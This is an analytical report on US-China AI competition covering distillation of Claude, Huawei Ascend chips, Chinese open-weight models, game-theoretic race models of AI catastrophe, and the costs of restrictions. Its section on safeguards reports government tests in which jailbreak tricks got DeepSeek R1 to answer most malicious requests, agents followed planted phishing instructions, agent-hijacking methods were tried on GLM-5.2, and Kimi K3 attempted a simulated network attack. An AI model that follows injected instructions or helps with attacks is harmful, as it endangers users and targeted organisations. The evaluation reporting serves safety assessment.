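So neither company built its coding tool because it had lost Claude. The withdrawal may still help these tools improve, since every engineer who moves to Qoder gives Alibaba examples of real programming work and complaints to act on, which Anthropic would otherwise have received. No published figures show how many engineers moved at either company, or whether their work slowed.

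### Huawei's chips

Substitution is clearer with chips, because Chinese companies have not been able to legally buy Nvidia's best ones since October 2022. An AI company can't easily make its own processors, so it has to buy a substitute, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese option.

Chinese companies used Huawei's chips to run finished models before they used them to train models. In January 2025, Huawei offered customers a small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 on its Ascend processors, but DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 on more than 2,000 Nvidia H800s (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*).

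On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. Its speed should satisfy customers. During a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

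At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Huawei Ascend chip generated about 118 yuan ($17.60) in revenue an hour, 37% of what an unnamed competitor's chip generated. DeepSeek did not disclose what either chip costs to buy, power and maintain (Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*). The Huawei chip is as economical as the competitor's only if its total cost is at most 37% as high.

TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as an Nvidia Blackwell chip and explains why Huawei's chip performs as well as it does. A model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch large amounts of data from memory. Huawei's chip has only 17% of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB200 but half its memory speed, so it is better suited to writing the answer than to reading the prompt.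 Even so, it produces only about 30% as many tokens as a GB200 at the same responsiveness.

DeepSeek's sample also favoured the Huawei chip, because the system had already processed and stored most of the prompt text, which spared the chip much of the work it does slowly. Pretraining cannot reuse stored work in this way and depends mostly on arithmetic, so successfully answering customers' prompts on these chips does not show that DeepSeek could train its next flagship model on them.

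DeepSeek's plans suggest that this is more than a demonstration. It intends to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. That is about 50,000 more than Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's large data centre in the same region, and the chips are newer. DeepSeek is also developing its own processor to depend less on both Nvidia and Huawei. But it has not given up on American hardware, since its new software still runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

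Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that outside pressure is forcing China to become self-reliant, and the state newspaper Global Times endorsed this view in *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*. Ren has seen the effect directly, because Huawei gains customers when Nvidia can't sell to them, but this also gives him an interest in describing it as a success. Beijing has added to the pressure from American controls by discouraging companies from buying even the Nvidia H200s that Washington was willing to license. Some of Huawei's sales therefore come from Chinese industrial policy, although that policy is partly a response to the American controls.

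### Why give the weights away?

A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights gives up some sales, because anyone can run the model without paying the developer. But it can gain users abroad very quickly, as several have.

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. Among new models adapted from an existing one, the share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

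These figures exaggerate adoption abroad. They group downloads by the developer's country, so they include downloads of Chinese models within China. They also include automated downloads, which are especially common for small models. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined. Among large models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B was far more popular than usual for its size, while DeepSeek V3.2 was less popular than usual.

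*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examines scientific papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose researchers used language models. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, researchers used Chinese open-weight models in 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions and 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after statistical adjustment. Researchers in the second group used non-Chinese open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones, in 18.5% of papers.

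Commercial use is harder to see. Jin and colleagues found that American patents rarely mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss both in their papers. They suspect that company lawyers prefer to leave Chinese models out. The investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks most American AI start-ups use Chinese open weights somewhere, but gives no count. Chinese models are important to at least some American products, such as Harvey's legal model, which is built on Kimi K3.

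Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish weights. A foreign company that would never send its documents to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. Alibaba can give away Qwen and charge for the cloud computing that many users need to run it. Outsiders also improve the models for free. Jin and colleagues examined 189 official American and Chinese releases and 1,792 versions that others had made from such models. The best of these versions often matched or beat the originals, especially among small models.

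Restrictions add to these reasons. A developer short of chips can't serve the whole world itself, but it can let hosting companies abroad run its model on their own chips. Users who have lost access to an American model, or fear they might, also have more reason to choose one that nobody can switch off. The Chinese government values open models partly for this kind of resilience. But it was already promoting open and collaborative innovation in 2015, and its 2021 Five-Year Plan supported open-source communities, both before the chip controls of October 2022.

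Commercial motives also explain the exceptions better than restrictions do. France's Mistral and America's Meta published model weights without facing American chip controls, as did OpenAI with GPT-OSS. Like most of the Chinese developers, Mistral and Meta were trying to catch up with better-known rivals. In November 2026, when Washington tightened the rules on rented chips, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. If restrictions were the main reason for openness, the tighter rules should have given Alibaba more reason to publish them. A company that thinks it can charge for its best model has a commercial reason to keep the weights closed.

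### Would easier access keep Chinese developers dependent?

If the threat of losing access encourages companies to build, reliable access might discourage them. Kevin Xu suggested on Interconnected that people who want to keep China behind might do well to allow some distillation. He argued that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, so a lab that relies on distillation will always be behind. But he doubted that this would work for long, because he thought smart and hardworking developers would overtake the teacher model whether or not they could keep distilling it.

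Huang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had distilled OpenAI's o1 themselves, worried more about the researchers, whose original work can suffer if they come to rely on distillation.

By the decision rule, an American supplier that wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent would sell to them cheaply and convince them that it would never stop. American policy in 2025 and 2026 was closer to the opposite. Anthropic's ban and the export order of June 2026 showed Chinese companies that they could lose access at any time, which gave them a strong reason to build substitutes. They could still get American models through relay services, personal subscriptions and other American suppliers, and use them to help build those substitutes.

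There is little evidence that access to American models has made Chinese developers passive. Anthropic says Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers, but Moonshot also designed new components for Kimi K3. ByteDance buys GPT for its products but reportedly refuses to train its own models on it.

The World Bank study found that, before any sanctions, Chinese firms filed more patents when they worked with American inventors. Firms with such ties also lost the most when Washington listed them. Contact with Americans had made them both more productive and more dependent. Continued access to American models could do the same for Chinese laboratories, and a government that wants to slow them down would have to decide which effect matters more.

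Western companies that build on Chinese open models also have to choose between relying on foreign models and developing alternatives. Sequoia Capital notes that if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, existing products would keep working but gradually fall behind. Beijing's draft export controls make that risk harder to ignore. Sequoia wants American labs to sell Western companies the right to train on their models' outputs, which would reduce the cost of building an alternative.

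## Do the restrictions make the race safer or more dangerous?

Restrictions make the race safer if they give American developers more time and those developers spend it on safety, but more dangerous if Chinese developers respond by taking bigger risks to catch up. Both can happen at once. Tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models than in American ones, but nobody has shown that distillation is the reason.

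### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

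Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or to 1 if its lead exceeds the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

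| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 85% |

If restrictions lengthen the lead by half and hostility stays the same, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If hostility also rises by half, safety stays at 0.2, and if hostility doubles, the leader takes fewer precautions than before the restrictions.

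The enmity that matters in this calculation is the runner-up's, meaning how much Beijing or a Chinese developer dreads an American win. American restrictions could well increase that dread.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, face a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, including its own, and a 67% chance if both teams know both. Cutting off contact would probably do little to reduce this knowledge, because public benchmarks already show roughly where each developer stands. They also note that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build trust and reach agreements.

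### Three things the simple model leaves out

The leader's closest rival may be American. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each rival can have its own level of enmity, the rival with the lowest Δ/e (its distance behind the leader divided by its enmity) limits the leader's safety. An American rival that is 0.02 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would limit it to 0.1. A Chinese rival that is 0.15 behind with an enmity of 0.75 would allow 0.2, so pushing it further back would not change the leader's safety. But if the American rival's enmity were only 0.05, the Chinese rival would set the limit, and a longer lead over China would raise it.

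The model also limits how bad a disaster can be, so that for a team with the maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two countries choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, and whoever wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it. The paper calculates how bad a loss of control must be, relative to the benefit of winning safely, for a country to pause if its rival does.

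In the model's harshest case, the winner takes everything and both countries have a good idea of what superintelligence requires. If the two are level, the threshold is 1.6 for both. If one leads by 0.1, the leader's threshold falls to 0.4 and the follower's rises to 2.8. A longer lead therefore makes the leader more willing to stop and the follower less willing. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the follower's threshold to about 1.7. An American promise to share the benefits of advanced AI might do that, if Beijing believed it.

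American leaders have tended to describe the AI competition as zero-sum. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this view, which it finds common among American policymakers and think tanks.

Neither model shows how a lead changes over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion (knowledge that spreads from the leader). As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn and diffusion slows, so catching a leader that stops completely takes 12 months.

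If both sides race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. The table shows how much that chance falls if the leader pauses but continues safety research.

| What the leader's government does | Time for the follower to catch up | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Cuts the follower's own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
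| Halves diffusion | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Gan uses the cut in research speed to represent hardware restrictions and the cut in diffusion to represent better protection of the leader's methods. Diffusion includes published papers and ideas that travel with researchers, as well as distillation. Halving all diffusion lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points, but about seven of those points come from the leader using the extra time for a longer pause.

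These results also assume that the danger ends when the leader finishes. If the follower carries on, the risk is 94% even after the leader's 12-month pause. It falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. The United States would then have a strong interest in Chinese developers learning from American safety research, even while trying to stop them learning anything else. The percentages follow from assumptions Gan chose for illustration, so they are useful for comparing policies but not as forecasts.

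### What a lead could buy

Anthropic supports restrictions in *2028* (2026), arguing that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

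Even a few months' lead can be valuable in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

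The military argument is similar. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view. He thinks it has been safe to assume since then that the military will use any commercial technology it finds helpful.

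These arguments support keeping Chinese developers behind, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead for safety. A company that is two months ahead of its nearest American rival may feel just as rushed whether China is six months or a year behind. Anthropic's claim about talks is also hard to reconcile with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a longer lead makes the follower less willing to pause. A government that has fallen far behind might still want to talk, but mainly about lifting the restrictions.

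### Police and military users in the redirected traffic

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customer requests on to Claude. Those requests are the most specific evidence of who uses Chinese models.

A Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked Kimi whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Engineers using DeepSeek were building a case management system for a city police force, including a tool that used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and exposed working passwords for a government database.

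The cases Anthropic published are good evidence that people doing police and military work use Kimi and DeepSeek, and that a company can end up helping them without selling them anything. They are much weaker evidence of how common such work is, because they are a few striking examples and Anthropic did not say what share of the requests they made up.

The cases also don't show that these users needed an American model. They had chosen Kimi or DeepSeek and presumably thought it was good enough. Claude may have given them better answers, and training on Claude may have improved the Chinese models they chose, but the cases don't establish either. Stopping the redirection would not have stopped the surveillance, because Moonshot would have answered with Kimi instead.

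### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. By September, it said that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. It also said its research had found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic did not publish the data behind either claim.

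There are good reasons to believe the first claim. Some of Claude's safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous requests before or after the model answers, so training another model on Claude's answers doesn't copy them. A developer collecting useful answers about code also has no reason to collect refusals. But any developer that trains a model has to add its own safeguards, whether or not it distils, so a Chinese model's safeguards may be weak because the company spent little on them.

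American government testers have found that Chinese models are easier to misuse, although the difference depends on the test. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, such as instructions to send phishing emails.

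The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were more mixed in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even when testers used a public trick |
| 10 longer tasks that involved writing software attacks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models but many more than American ones |
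| Publicly known methods of hijacking an agent | None succeeded |
| Hijacking methods developed for each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones |

CAISI tested the American models with their separate filters on, as the public uses them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. This is a fair comparison of what a malicious user can get hold of, but a less fair one of how the developers trained their models. Z.ai's own paid service might also have performed better.

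GLM-5.2 also complicates the argument that distillation leads to weak safeguards. American agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling Claude and GPT, yet its model refused more often than other Chinese models. This is weak evidence against the argument, because GLM-5.2 may not have been trained on answers from the campaign Anthropic described. That campaign took place in June and July 2026, around and after the model's release. A better test would be to train the same model with and without another model's answers, add the same safeguards to both versions, and compare them.

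What happened to the safeguards may not matter much for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Even a model with excellent safeguards can therefore become dangerous if it is capable enough. UK AISI and CAISI found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write software attacks. K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

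This weakens the claim that blocking distillation preserves safeguards, but it strengthens the argument for delay. Once the weights of a model like K3 are public, nobody can withdraw them. If restrictions delay the next such model by three months, defenders have three more months to repair flaws using stronger American models. The same argument applies to American companies that publish weights.

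### What the restrictions cost

Providers that block Chinese users also can't see what those users do. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of Claude use by institutions belonging to adversarial states and found about 35 research projects in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped someone develop a weapon. Anthropic says AI companies can now learn things about such work that even governments don't know. If those scientists moved to an open-weight model on their own computers, no American company would see their questions.

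Anthropic instead wants providers to offer help with the most sensitive biology only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. The scientists had got round its restrictions and were getting real help with their research while it watched them. Checking users first seems right for the most dangerous subjects, where one good answer could do more harm than watching the user could prevent. For ordinary programming or chemistry, refusing does less good, and the information gained by watching may be worth more.

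Restrictions can also provoke retaliation and make cooperation harder. Beijing can withhold rare earths from American manufacturers, and it has proposed its own export controls on AI. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and eventual coordination with China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called this an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation in his essay, so Chinese readers could easily see the safety proposal as part of the same campaign.

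Supporters of restrictions can reply that Beijing's drive for self-reliance began before the American controls. The Chinese government had launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its chip investment fund years earlier. In September 2026, the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, the same month American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Hostility has evidently not ended contact, but it may still affect what the two sides are willing to tell each other, which outsiders can't observe.

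Open research is more exposed to the restrictions than the large companies are. University teams use commercial models to produce training data, and many publish the data and the resulting models so that others can check their work. A rule that treats every breach of a provider's terms as an attack would discourage this. Researchers who study how models reason also lose material when providers hide that reasoning from everyone. If Congress bars federal agencies from using models derived from Chinese ones, agencies may also be unable to use what American researchers build on Qwen.

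Researchers can distil open-weight models instead of closed ones. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a policy meant to reduce dependence on China could leave American academics relying on Chinese models. Congress could avoid some of this harm by limiting penalties to large-scale fraud, as the Center for Data Innovation proposed.

Ordinary customers face smaller burdens, such as identity checks and mistaken suspensions. These are easier to justify if the restrictions work, but most of the evidence so far that they do comes from the companies that impose them.

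### Prices, hidden reasoning and delayed releases

Chinese competition affects American prices mainly for cheaper models. In September 2025, NIST found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that by the spring of 2026, DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model in the comparison.

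Chinese companies have put less pressure on the expensive end of the market. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor when selling to businesses (TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026)). Since then, Kimi K3 has come out and Harvey has built its legal model on it, so Anthropic may face more competition now.

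A company with comfortable profits can more easily afford to test a model for another month. Restrictions protect some of those profits if they keep Chinese rivals further behind, but the company could spend the money on racing instead. American companies would also face pressure on prices even without Chinese competition, because a business that finds Claude too expensive can switch to a cheaper Google model.

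Fear of copying has limited what customers can see and edit. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts have been unable to edit the earlier part of a conversation that led to that reasoning. Lawful developers therefore have less control over their own software, and outside researchers have less evidence of why a model misbehaved. The company that makes the model can still monitor it by reading the full reasoning, but others have to trust the company's account.

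The same fear gives companies a commercial reason to keep their strongest models private for longer. ChinaTalk argues that this could help both safety and the American lead. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months. If American companies spent an extra six months testing each model before release, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change.

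A longer wait before release would give the developer's own testers more time, but outside researchers would see the model later. The developer could also use the unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying release might not slow development. A company that waits alone loses customers to American rivals that don't, so a longer wait would probably require a rule that applies to all of them.

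### Slowing down with China behind

Rivalry with China is the usual argument against slowing AI development. Trump has opposed calls for a slowdown because he wants to preserve the American lead. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

Others argue that the United States could slow down without losing the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. ChinaTalk argues that limits on American companies' compute or automated research would erase much of the lead but probably not all of it, because Chinese developers depend on following American ones and would slow down too.

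Whether slowing down reduces the risk also depends on how a country does it. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period cuts the risk from 80% to 29%. A rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high raises the risk to 97% if the follower keeps racing. This rule slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up at that point. Without a follower, the rule would reduce the danger from the leader's own models.

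Amodei has argued for both slower AI development and a longer lead over China. He wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies. He therefore backed tighter limits on chips, stronger protection against model theft and action against distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objected that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower joins a pause when its fear of catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. It noted that Amodei's essay devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about AI incidents.

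Dario Amodei returned to the question on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of its passage on China, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. But he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included China.

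The essay also shows how much of the lead Amodei is prepared to give up. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a 12-month one. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days (Freedom Bunker). If progress stopped during a 90-day wait and China kept its pace, the wait would use up half of a six-month lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the previous model. But the wait would apply to each new frontier model, so a company that trained two a year would lose time twice a year.
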